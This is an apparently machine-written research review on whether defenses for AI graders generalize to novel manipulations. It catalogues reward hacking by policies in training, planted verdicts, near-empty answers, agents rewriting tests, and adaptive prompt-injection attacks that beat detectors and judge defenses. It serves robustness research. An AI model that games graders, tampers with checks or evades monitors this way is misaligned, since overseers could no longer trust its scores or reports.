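# Whether Defenses Against Known Grader Manipulations Generalize to Novel Ones

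## Graders, manipulations and what counts as novel

A grader is any system that scores the output of an AI system. Developers rely on graders because a language model writes far more responses during training than people could read, and researchers use them to compare finished models. A manipulation is a feature of a response that raises its grade without raising its quality, such as a line announcing that the answer is correct. Developers usually build defenses using manipulations they have already seen. It is unsettled whether these defenses also stop manipulations that nobody had seen when the defenses were built. The evidence is hard to interpret without defining some terms, because "unseen" can mean several different things.

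### How a response becomes a grade

A reward model is a language model that returns a number in place of text. Developers take an ordinary language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in one that outputs a single score. They then train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people preferred (the "chosen" response) and one that they did not (the "rejected" response). If c and r are the scores of the two, training minimizes

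loss = −log( exp(c) / (exp(c) + exp(r)) ),

which Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, describe as the standard objective. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points. The pairs hold no record of why people preferred one response. If longer answers won more often, length alone can come to raise the score.

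A judge is a language model that grades in words or with a verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two inputs: the responses being evaluated and a context that may include instructions, criteria and worked examples. A judge gives an absolute assessment of one response, a preference between two, or a ranking of three or more. Because the judge receives the response and the instructions as one piece of text, it can treat words inside the response as instructions or as a verdict.

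A verifier decides whether an answer is correct. The simplest verifiers apply a rule, such as comparing the final answer with a reference, or run a program against tests. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured three rule-based verifiers for mathematics and found that over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But they also rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because the answer was written in a different form from the reference (0.5π instead of 90°).

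That loss pushes developers toward judges as verifiers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that receive a question, a reference answer and a response, and return YES or NO, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Some of these verifiers are generative and write out reasoning before the verdict, while others are discriminative and output the verdict directly. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) points out that when a judge answers in a single word, its decision depends only on the model's internal score for "No" minus its score for "Yes". A manipulation succeeds if it pushes that difference below zero.

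Reinforcement learning trains a model using the grades its responses receive. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to the same prompt. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used groups of eight. The grader scores each response, and the training step makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the grader accepts one response in eight, giving it a reward of 1 and the others 0, the average reward is 0.125, and the accepted response is 0.875 above it. The training step is the same whatever the reason the grader accepted the response, so if that response was empty, the policy becomes more likely to write empty responses. A policy that earns its reward this way, instead of by doing the task, is reward hacking.

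### Families of manipulation

Researchers sort manipulations into families, groups that work in the same way. Huang and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues collected short strings that fool verifiers. Tamber and colleagues attacked reward models with edits and insertions. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, merged eleven public datasets on reward hacking, some of them with records of AI agents that changed the test instead of passing it. The main families look like this:

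| Family | Harmless example | Usual target |
|---|---|---|
| Near-empty answers | A lone "{" where the solution should be | Judges used as verifiers |
| Bare claims of correctness | "C'est correct", with no work shown | Judges used as verifiers |
| Verdicts planted in the answer | "After careful analysis: Final Decision: Yes" | Judges used as verifiers |
| Small token edits | A poor answer with letters or words swapped until its score rises | Reward models |
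| Inserted irrelevant sentences | A stray encyclopedia sentence in an otherwise good answer | Reward models |
| Padding and flattery | A recommendation letter stuffed with superlatives; agreement with a user's mistaken opinion | Graders of style or helpfulness |
| Tampering with tests | A checking function rewritten so that it always passes | Verifiers that run tests |

The boundaries between families are partly a matter of convention. Lyu and colleagues count a planted verdict in full-width letters, the same verdict wrapped in typesetting code and the same verdict repeated five times as three separate families, while the table above would put all three in one row. A defense that stops an "unseen family" under their division may therefore have stopped only a reworded member of a known family under the table's. Members of the same family also behave differently. Lyu and colleagues found that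 a judge's acceptance rate for a single string can differ by up to 67 percentage points from the judge's average for that string's family.

### Degrees of novelty

The mildest kind of novelty is a new string from a known family, such as an inserted sentence that differs from the ones used in training. A new family is a harder case. Researchers check it with a held-out family test, in which they leave one family out of training and then measure the defense on it.

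The hardest manipulations to defend against come from an opponent who optimizes against the defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) contrasts static tests, which replay a fixed list of old attacks, with adaptive attacks, whose makers know the defense and use substantial computing power to design or tune an attack to beat it. An optimized manipulation can come from a known family, as when someone tunes an old trick until it works again.

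Tamber and colleagues found that a reward model can resist new examples of a known manipulation but fail against a search that uses other kinds of edits. They trained the model on responses with unrelated sentences inserted. When they inserted sentences that were not in its training data, a good response's score rose in only 0.03% of cases, compared with 2.33% for a model without this training. They then ran a search that edits a rejected response step by step, keeps the highest-scoring versions and stops when the response outscores the chosen one. The search succeeded in 85% to 98% of attempts, depending on the type of edit. The two tests defined success differently, since any rise in score counted for the insertions, whereas an edited response had to outscore a better one. The model had also not been trained on these types of edits, so the comparison does not show whether the search or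 the unfamiliar edits caused the failures.

Another model from the same study helps to separate them. It was trained on token swaps chosen using its own gradients, one swap at a time. A full search using the same kind of swap still succeeded in 68% of attempts, down from 95% without the training. Optimization alone was therefore enough to defeat the defense most of the time, even though the family was known. The training did make the search harder, raising the average number of edits from 94 to 258 (with failed searches counted at the limit of 512).

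The gap arises because a static test measures how often a defense fails on examples drawn from some collection, while an optimizing opponent needs only one failure and can keep looking for it. A defense that fails on one candidate in a thousand will look excellent on a static test of a few hundred items. But an opponent who tries n independent candidates succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which passes 99% at about 4,600 tries. The search by Tamber and colleagues could score 256 candidates at each of 512 steps, or about 131,000 for a single response, and it built on the best ones so far rather than drawing them blindly.

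### Two kinds of opponent

Some manipulations come from outside authors who want a better grade, such as a student whose essay is graded automatically or a company with a model on a public leaderboard. They may plant instructions in the text or make small surface changes, even to punctuation and emoji, as Al Masoud and colleagues catalogue. Outside authors are dangerous because they can plan. They can read about the defense, practice on a small open model, and try the attack on the real judge only once it is ready.

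A policy in training does not intend to fool its grader. It writes responses, and the training step reinforces whatever earned reward, but the result can still look like an attack. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a verifier that they had fine-tuned themselves. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward surged, while an independent check by OpenAI's GPT-4o showed no matching gain in correct answers. Most of the exploits they found were either a single symbol such as "{" or long runs of gibberish. Nobody had supplied these; the policy had happened to produce them, and the verifier had accepted them. An exploit needs both steps, so a policy may never exploit a flaw that someone outside training could use immediately. Lyu and colleagues multiply the rate at which the policy produces a manipulation by the rate at which the grader accepts it, and call the product exposure.

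The difference affects which defenses are worth having. Li and colleagues describe it using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Strings that attackers construct with gradient methods have perplexities of a million or more, and a policy would practically never write them. The strings that Li and colleagues searched for have perplexities between about 1 and 100, so ordinary sampling could produce them. The division is probably less clear than these figures suggest, because training changes what a policy is likely to write. Text that is improbable at first can become more likely, and the policy of Huang and colleagues ended up writing gibberish. Tamber and colleagues even call a policy in training an adaptive adversary, and much of the disagreement over defenses is about whether that description is right.

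### Detectors and hardened graders

Defenders can leave the grader unchanged and add a detector, a separate model or rule that flags manipulated responses. Quan and colleagues, for instance, gave six language models the record of a task and a response, and asked each for the probability that the response was reward hacking. A detector can flag a suspicious response without determining what grade it deserves, and a developer can then discard the response or pass it to a person.

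Developers harden a grader by changing the grader itself, usually through adversarial training, which means training it on manipulated examples with the correct labels. The hardened grader must give the right grade without a separate detector, whether or not the answer is manipulated. It typically fails by becoming too strict and rejecting correct answers, whereas an overcautious detector flags honest work.

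If a detector's flags lower the reward, the detector becomes part of the grader, and training also favors responses that escape detection.

### Three measures

The false-positive rate of a grader is the share of wrong or empty responses that it accepts as correct. For manipulations, the rate can refer to a single string or to a whole set. Suppose that each of ten strings fools a judge on a different tenth of the questions. The rate per string is 10%, but every question has a string that fools the judge, so the rate for the set is 100%. Li and colleagues report both kinds of rate. Quan and colleagues instead use the term for the share of honest responses that a detector flags. With the same cut-off for all detectors, that share was 2.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 35.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano.

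The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed. Tamber and colleagues attacked three rejected responses for each of 100 prompts, so 255 successes in 300 attempts give a rate of 85%. The rate depends on what counts as success and how long the attacker may search. In the same study, a smaller search budget made an adversarially trained model look much more robust than it was.

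AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two manipulated responses score 90 and 40 and two honest ones score 60 and 10, the manipulated response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. The six detectors in the study by Quan and colleagues ranged from 0.817 to 0.962. Because AUROC measures only ranking and doesn't set a cut-off, a detector with a good AUROC can still flag many honest responses. Pooling data from several sources can also inflate the AUROC if the detector mostly separates obvious hacks in one source from obviously honest responses in another.

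### Four views

Nasr and colleagues hold that defenses fitted to known attacks fail once an opponent adapts to them. They broke twelve published defenses, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. Those defenses protected language models, not graders, against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its maker's rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model processes). Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, think that training a judge on examples of some manipulations protects it against others. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that reward models become harder to hack after training on adversarial responses found with reinforcement learning. *RubricArmor* (2026) represents the view that repeated repair is enough. Its method searches for responses that satisfy a scoring rubric but fail the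 task, revises the rubric to catch them, and repeats until the rubric settles. Huang and colleagues emphasize the grader's design, and advise developers to use rules wherever they are accurate enough and to prefer discriminative verifiers where a model has to decide.

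## What happened to defenses against adversarial images

The view that fitted defenses fail rests largely on research into image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into classes such as "truck" or "airplane". An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people don't notice, but the classifier mislabels it. Three studies between 2017 and 2020 retested 32 published defenses, one of them for speech recognition. Their attacks at least partly defeated 30 of the 32, and the two that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The accuracies in these studies are out of date because they describe classifiers of that period, but Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 when they retested defenses for language models.

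An attacker on images works under a limit, because unlimited changes could turn the picture into one of something else. The most common limit, L∞, caps the change to any single pixel value, often at about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other limits cap the sum of all the changes (L1) or their Euclidean length (L2). The attacker computes the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the classifier's loss. They move all the pixels a small step in that direction, trim the result back to the limit, and repeat. Even one step can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier of handwritten digits to 99.2% accuracy, and a single step with a looser limit of 0.3 cut that to 6.4%.

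### Ten detectors

Early defenders had little success getting classifiers to label adversarial examples correctly, so many tried to detect them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten detectors from seven papers. Each relied on a supposed difference between adversarial and natural images. Three used a second neural network to find the difference, and the others used statistical tests, blurring or added randomness. Several designers had tested their detectors only on simple attacks, which took no account of the detector. One detector, which used the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of such attacks.

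Carlini and Wagner first tried a stronger attack that still ignored the detector. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed. The best version of the inner-layer detector they could train caught 81% of the altered pictures but also flagged 28% of the natural ones. Next they gave the attacker full knowledge and added the detector's output to the quantity that the attack minimizes, so that it searched for pictures that fooled both the classifier and the detector. This attack beat all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

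One of the ten defenses shows how much results can differ between a static test and an adaptive one. It added an extra class, "adversarial", to a digit classifier. The classifier caught 98.5% of altered digits that it had not seen in training. After training only on attacks that aimed for any wrong answer, it also recognized attacks that aimed for a particular one, so what it learned carried over to new examples. But when Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on the defended model itself, the attack succeeded every time, and the defense increased the average change to the image that the attack needed by only 10%.

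Another detector worked for a reason its designers had missed. They had found that adversarial digits contain patterns of variation that natural digits almost never show. Carlini and Wagner traced these patterns to the border of the picture, which is nearly always blank in the digit dataset but which the attacks had changed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small color pictures in ten classes, the difference disappeared. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged.

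The most successful detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged a picture if the answers varied. On CIFAR-10, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, but people still could not see them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of weak defenses were not significantly more resilient than their individual parts, and that pictures made to beat one defense often beat others too.

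### Hiding the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine argued that their defenses withstood an attacker with full access to the network, and most had tested them with repeated gradient steps like those described above. But seven of the nine owed their good results to what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defenses deprived the attack of a usable gradient without correcting the classifier's errors.

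Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of digits. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.67. Because such a small change leaves the row the same, the computed gradient is zero or useless, and an ordinary attack can't use it to decide how to change the image. But a change from 0.69 to 0.71 adds a 1 to the row, and enough such changes across an image still produce a wrong answer. Someone who tests the defense with ordinary gradient steps sees the attack fail and may conclude that no attack would work.

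Athalye and colleagues recovered the direction by running the real encoding when classifying the picture, but computing the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth function of similar shape. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. The designers had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own attack. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0% at the same limit, and to 1% at half of it.

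Randomness can also make gradients useless. One defense resized each picture and padded its edges at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice misled the attacker about the next. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy and dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. Other defenses used a long chain of computation that made the gradient vanish or explode. PixelDefend, which cleans up a picture with a second neural network before classifying it, fell from a reported 46% accuracy to 9% when the attackers approximated the gradient instead of computing it through the whole chain.

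Of the seven defenses with obfuscated gradients, six fell completely. The attack on the seventh succeeded 45% of the time.

A developer can check for this problem without inventing a new attack. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, and random guessing should not find errors that gradient steps miss. An attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. A version of thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed the first check in its designers' own results. It scored 80% against their full-access attack but only 67% against pictures made to fool a different model, which should have been a warning that the 80% might overstate its robustness.

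### Thirteen defenses with better tests

These criticisms changed how researchers tested. Almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether the newer defenses were therefore sound. They chose thirteen from three leading conferences to represent different ideas, and published the results for every one they had chosen. They circumvented all thirteen. Some of the results on CIFAR-10 were:

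| Defense | Designers' result | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Group of models trained to differ in their wrong answers | 48.4% accuracy | 0% |
| Group of models combined through an error-correcting code | 57% accuracy | Under 5% |
| Detector that measures reactions to random noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% |
| Network built to block gradients, plus adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
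| Average over blends with other pictures | About 57% accuracy | 43.9% |
| Adversarially trained detectors used as a classifier | 55% accuracy | 37% |

The defenses in the last two rows kept a good part of their accuracy, but this is weak evidence for the ideas behind them. The model in the fifth row already scored 42.5% without the blending, and the detectors in the last row scored below ordinary adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the original tests could not show the techniques' worth, not that every technique is worthless. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the findings.

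The original tests often had simple flaws. For the first defense in the table, the designers had run their attacks for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques to strengthen the attack. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Three attempts per picture brought it to 7%, a different kind of attack to 5%, and repeats of that attack to 0%. Other designers had reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own. This is a weak test because a defense can be built to stop any given attack and still not be robust. No single strategy beat all thirteen defenses, so Tramèr and colleagues doubt that a fixed automatic test could ever replace an attack designed by hand.

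Some of the defenses made the adversarial training that their designers had combined them with less effective. The most extreme case is the gradient-blocking network in the table, which scored 0.16%. A defense that discards random pixels and reconstructs the picture scored 32% with adversarial training, while adversarial training alone scores over 40% on the same kind of network. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30% in the 2018 retest, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training alone. In each case, the defense had probably weakened the attack used to generate training examples, so the model never trained on the images that caused its worst errors. The same could happen to a grader if developers train it only on the manipulations that a weak search finds.

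### What lasted

The two ICLR defenses that survived were both versions of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues gave it its standard form, as a problem of finding network weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E( max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ).

Here x is a picture, y its correct class and δ a change to the picture. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, L is the loss, and E is the average over pictures. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst permitted change to each picture, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to make that loss small. In practice, training alternates between the two. For CIFAR-10, the attack takes seven gradient steps from a random starting point, and the network then learns from the altered pictures with their correct labels. If the true inner maximum is small for a picture, no change in S can fool the network on it, including changes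 nobody has thought of yet.

A gradient search might miss the alteration that raises the network's loss the most. To see how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around the same picture. The final losses were all close together, with no extreme outliers, which is evidence but not proof that other gradient methods won't find anything much worse. They also found that networks trained on attacks of just one large step learned to handle those attacks, but had no robustness to attacks of several steps within the same limit. Their best CIFAR-10 network, trained on multi-step attacks, classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8% under the strongest full-access attack they tried. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate that result, though it was far less impressive than many reported results that later did not hold up.

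Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the search with a proof. Their method classifies many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture barely alters the range of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn an answer that leads by a wide margin. The size of the lead determines how large a change the answer is guaranteed to withstand. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 49% of the answers were both correct and certified against any change with an L2 length below 0.5. This limit is so small that shifting one color value of one pixel by half its range would reach it.

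Both methods avoid the weakness of fitted defenses by covering a whole set of changes instead of a list of known attacks. But someone has to define the set first, and neither method guarantees protection against changes outside it. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, trained with a limit of 0.3, lost accuracy sharply just beyond that limit.

### Changes outside the set

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to one kind of attack sometimes cannot extend to another. In their simplified task, the classifier sees many weak clues and one strong clue, a value of +1 or −1 that usually matches the class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each shifted toward the right class by 0.02 but with random noise of size 1. Their sum still indicates the right class about 98% of the time. An attacker who may change every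 value by 0.04 can't flip the strong clue but can reverse the shift in all the weak ones. An attacker who may change the values by 2 in total can flip the strong clue but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones, which is typically around 200. A classifier must therefore rely on the strong clue to resist the first attacker and on the weak clues to resist the second, and no classifier does better than guessing when averaged over the two.

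Tramèr and Boneh found a similar but less extreme conflict in real pictures. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against L∞ changes scored 71.0% against them. When the attacker could choose between L∞ and L1 changes for each picture, the score was 16.4%. With a choice between L∞ changes and small rotations and shifts, it was 8.7%. Training on both kinds of change raised these scores to 61.1% and 65.7%, though the resulting models were in general somewhat less accurate than separate models for each kind. This training didn't include combinations of the two kinds, and an attacker who combined a small rotation with a reduced amount of pixel noise lowered the 65.7% to 56.0%.

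In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) in effect tested defenses on families of attacks held out of training, using an attacker that optimizes. They trained 48 models against various attacks and proposed a score based on six attacks that a defense should not have been trained on. Four of these were new, including artificial fog and snow that the attacker arranges to do the most damage. The score compares a model's accuracy under each attack with the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training against that attack. A score of 50 means that the model is about half as accurate under the six attacks as models trained against each one.

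An ordinary model scored 14.0. The best model with L∞ training scored 42.3, and the best with L2 training 50.7. Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defenses provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks, which seems a little harsh given that the score more than tripled. But part of the gain may come from similarity between the attacks, since one of the six uses the L1 limit, which is closely related mathematically to the two used in training. More worryingly, as the L∞ limit in training grew from 4 to 32 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255), the score against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the score on the six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Past a certain point, more intensive training improved robustness to the known attack but reduced it for the unknown ones, and tests on the known attack alone would have missed the decline.

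*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives more reason for hope. It replaces pixel limits with LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal representations of two pictures and roughly tracks how different they look to people. The classifier trains against changes of any form that are small by this measure. The paper reports that the defense generalizes to kinds of attack its designers had not foreseen, and suggests extending the approach to text. This widens the set S in the direction Mądry and colleagues wanted when they called for better notions of similarity than pixel limits. For graders, the natural counterpart would be the set of all changes that leave the quality of a response the same, but recognizing that set requires a reliable measure of quality, which the grader was supposed to provide.

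### How far the comparison with graders goes

Graded responses differ from adversarial images most in how much an attacker can change. A manipulation of a grader can replace the whole response, as when a policy submits a lone "{" instead of a solution. This makes defense harder, because adversarial training and certified bounds can be relied on only for a stated set of changes, and nobody can state a small set that covers grader manipulations. It also makes defense easier, because any reader can tell that "{" is not a solution, whereas image defenders had to handle changes that people could not see. A grader that checks whether the work is there may not need to recognize the trick. The image results apply most directly to small token edits, which are the manipulations most similar to adversarial images.

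Attackers usually have less access to a grader than the image attackers had, which helps the grader's defenders. The image retests gave the attacker the network's weights, but a company on a public leaderboard usually doesn't have the judge's weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that the field had focused on attackers with full access, and leaves open whether the broken defenses would hold against adaptive attackers with less access. The advantage may be small, though. Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker who knew only the type of detector, and who trained a copy on separate data and attacked the copy. The resulting pictures worked 98% of the time against the detector with the extra "adversarial" class. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks which see only a classifier's final answer can match gradient attacks if they run for long enough. If the grader is an open model, an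 attacker can download it and get the same access as the image attackers.

A policy in training gets only scores from the grader, not gradients. This makes its search weaker than the image attackers' in one respect, but it also means that obfuscating the grader's gradients would not protect against it. Defenses that only make gradient search fail, including most of the 2018 group, should be useless against such a policy.

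Researchers retested the image defenses exactly as published, whereas a developer who notices reward hacking can stop the training run and repair the grader. But Athalye and colleagues would count the repaired grader as a new defense and would want a new adaptive attack on it before believing that the repair had worked.

Finally, image attackers computed a separate change for each picture, and that change didn't need to work on any other. A policy gains most from manipulations that work on many prompts, because training keeps reinforcing those. A grader with thousands of scattered errors, each tied to one response, could therefore do very badly on an image-style test and still be usable for training. This is a reason to expect better results for graders than for image classifiers, but it no longer applies if one short string fools the grader on almost every prompt.

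## Adaptive attacks on language-model defenses and judges

Gradient attacks defeated most of the image defenses but work less well on text. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but not a word, and replacing one word can have large, unpredictable effects on a model's output. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable for this reason. Retests of language-model defenses therefore rely mostly on trial and error, in which the attacker submits a text, sees the result and revises it. These retests are a better guide to graders than the image retests because a policy in training also learns only from the scores its attempts receive.

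### Twelve defenses retested

Nasr and colleagues released their retest in October 2025, and it appeared at USENIX Security in 2026. Three of the twelve defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special symbols, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that its designers optimized against known jailbreaks. Three others (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks. Four more (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are detectors that screen text.

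The remaining two defenses depend on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the untrusted text, and raises an alarm if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON protects agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, by running the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes any of the same actions in both runs, the untrusted text probably caused them.

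All the attacks repeat the same loop of proposing texts, scoring them, and using the promising ones to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways, and chose the ones they expected to work best against each defense. They tried gradient search only on RPO. In their reinforcement learning attack, a language model wrote a text, saw the defended system's response and a score, and tried again, with five attempts per session. GRPO, the method that developers use to train policies, then made the better attempts more likely. In the evolutionary search, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another rated the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. The fourth method was a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

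The table shows how seven of the defenses did when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the agent. The fixed attack is a standard template not tailored to the defense. The number of queries is the median across successful searches.

| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Evolutionary search succeeds | Queries to first success | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
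| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The other five defenses did no better. MetaSecAlign's designers reported an attack success rate of 2%, and the search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO in 98% of cases, and against Circuit Breakers and StruQ in 100%. Data Sentinel's designers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the new attack got past it every time and made the model do a different task from the one it had been given, with over 80% accuracy.

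The evolutionary search tried other languages, unusual encodings and fake system logs, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy that was missing from the literature. Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's task as a required step before the user's. The defenses therefore failed mostly against optimized attacks from known families. This counts against the idea that a defense only needs exposure to enough families, although most of these defenses were trained on fixed collections of attacks or not trained at all.

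PIGuard resisted the attacks best of the seven defenses, but an agent using it completed only 39% of its normal tasks, compared with 74% without a defense. The attack success rate also depended on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a defense and between 47% and 81% of the time with one. Nasr and colleagues think a bigger search would raise these rates, but they did not run one.

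They also left out defenses that make an agent plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These defenses work for only some tasks, but they are an important exception because their protection comes from the system's design rather than from examples of attacks.

People did better than the automated search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while each scenario had at least one person who succeeded. That comparison favors the people because it sets hundreds of competitors against a single run of the search. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

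### Attackers that learn from replies

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had broken eight defenses for agents a few months earlier, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested two small open models on 100 cases and gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defense. Without defenses, ordinary attacks succeeded 56% of the time against Vicuna-7B and 9% against Llama 3 8B. Most defenses lowered these rates, and adversarial training cut Vicuna-7B's to 12%. But attacks adapted to each defense all succeeded more than 50% of the time.

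Two of the eight defenses resemble ones proposed for judges. One paraphrases the untrusted text to disrupt carefully chosen wording. Attack strings that weren't adapted to the paraphrasing succeeded 8% of the time against Llama, but strings optimized to survive it succeeded 54% of the time. The other defense asks a language model whether a text contains an attack. It caught 72% of the original attacks on Llama but almost none of the adapted ones. Zhan and colleagues tested each defense alone, so a combination might have done better.

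In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested attackers that saw only the defender's replies and the results of earlier attempts. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios in which an agent must not leak a secret, make a wrong decision or take a forbidden action. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, for 945 battles in total. The attacker had up to 15 attempts per battle, and the defender had no memory of earlier attempts.

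On the first attempt, attacks succeeded against Opus and GPT-5.4 in 0% of battles and against Gemini in 1%. Within 15 attempts, the rates rose to 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and they were still rising at the fifteenth. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures, which the later version of the paper replaced. Extra attempts alone would raise the success rate somewhat, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, compared with none of 36 when it had the same number of attempts but no history.

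In one scenario that closely resembles grader manipulation, the defender decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes text that the defender reads, such as an authors' rebuttal with a forged update to a reviewer's score. In a larger run of this scenario, the attack succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 battles, against GPT-5.4 in one and against Opus in none. Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph to the defender's prompt, telling it to trust the main task description over later additions that contradicted it. Across the three defenders, successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 to none. The paragraph did not help in a scenario about leaking a password, where attacks succeeded in 18 of 45 battles both with and without it.

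The paragraph's success against forged scores is evidence for the defense, because the attacker could see the replies and adjust. But the attacker had only 15 attempts. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 and defeated other defenses that changed only the prompt.

### Rules for a fair test

Nasr and colleagues borrow heavily from computer security in their rules for testing a defense. The attack must be adaptive and well resourced, because the test should establish whether the defense holds, not how many resources it takes to break. They would not call a defense secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs could break it in a day. A collection of old attacks is an inadequate test because it is too small and too easy to overfit. Defenses should at least withstand automated attacks, but passing them should not become the goal. The designers should also try to break the defense by hand, then release it in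 a form that others can easily attack.

Someone also has to check the attacks that are scored as successful. Nasr and colleagues did this by hand after their reinforcement learning attacker hacked its reward. In one test of StruQ, the attacker could choose both the phrase the model was supposed to produce and the text that would prompt it. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This earned high scores but revealed nothing about StruQ.

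Passing such a test shows that a serious attempt to break the defense failed, but it can't prove that the defense is robust. Jain and colleagues add that the result depends on the attacker model, the number of attempts and each side's memory, so a success rate reported without these details is hard to interpret.

### Judges and their defenses

Studies of judges rarely follow these rules. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobustJudge, a framework that tests 15 attacks on judges and seven defenses. Eight of the attacks are fixed tricks, such as an empty answer or fake reasoning that praises the response, and the other seven use optimization. The researchers found re-tokenization and a detector to be the most effective defenses. Re-tokenization splits some words into unusual pieces before the judge reads them, which disrupts attacks that depend on exact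 tokens. The detector is a language model that checks whether a response is trying to override the grading task.

With re-tokenization, the average attack success rate was 17%, while it stayed above 60% with each of the three other defenses that alter the judge's input. But these were static tests, in which Li, Xu and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to any defense. RobustJudge produces the manipulated response before applying the defense, so the optimized attacks could not adapt to re-tokenization. The researchers also limited the number of steps in the optimized attacks to save computing power. Paraphrasing, which disrupts exact wording in a similar way, did not withstand the adapted attacks of Zhan and colleagues.

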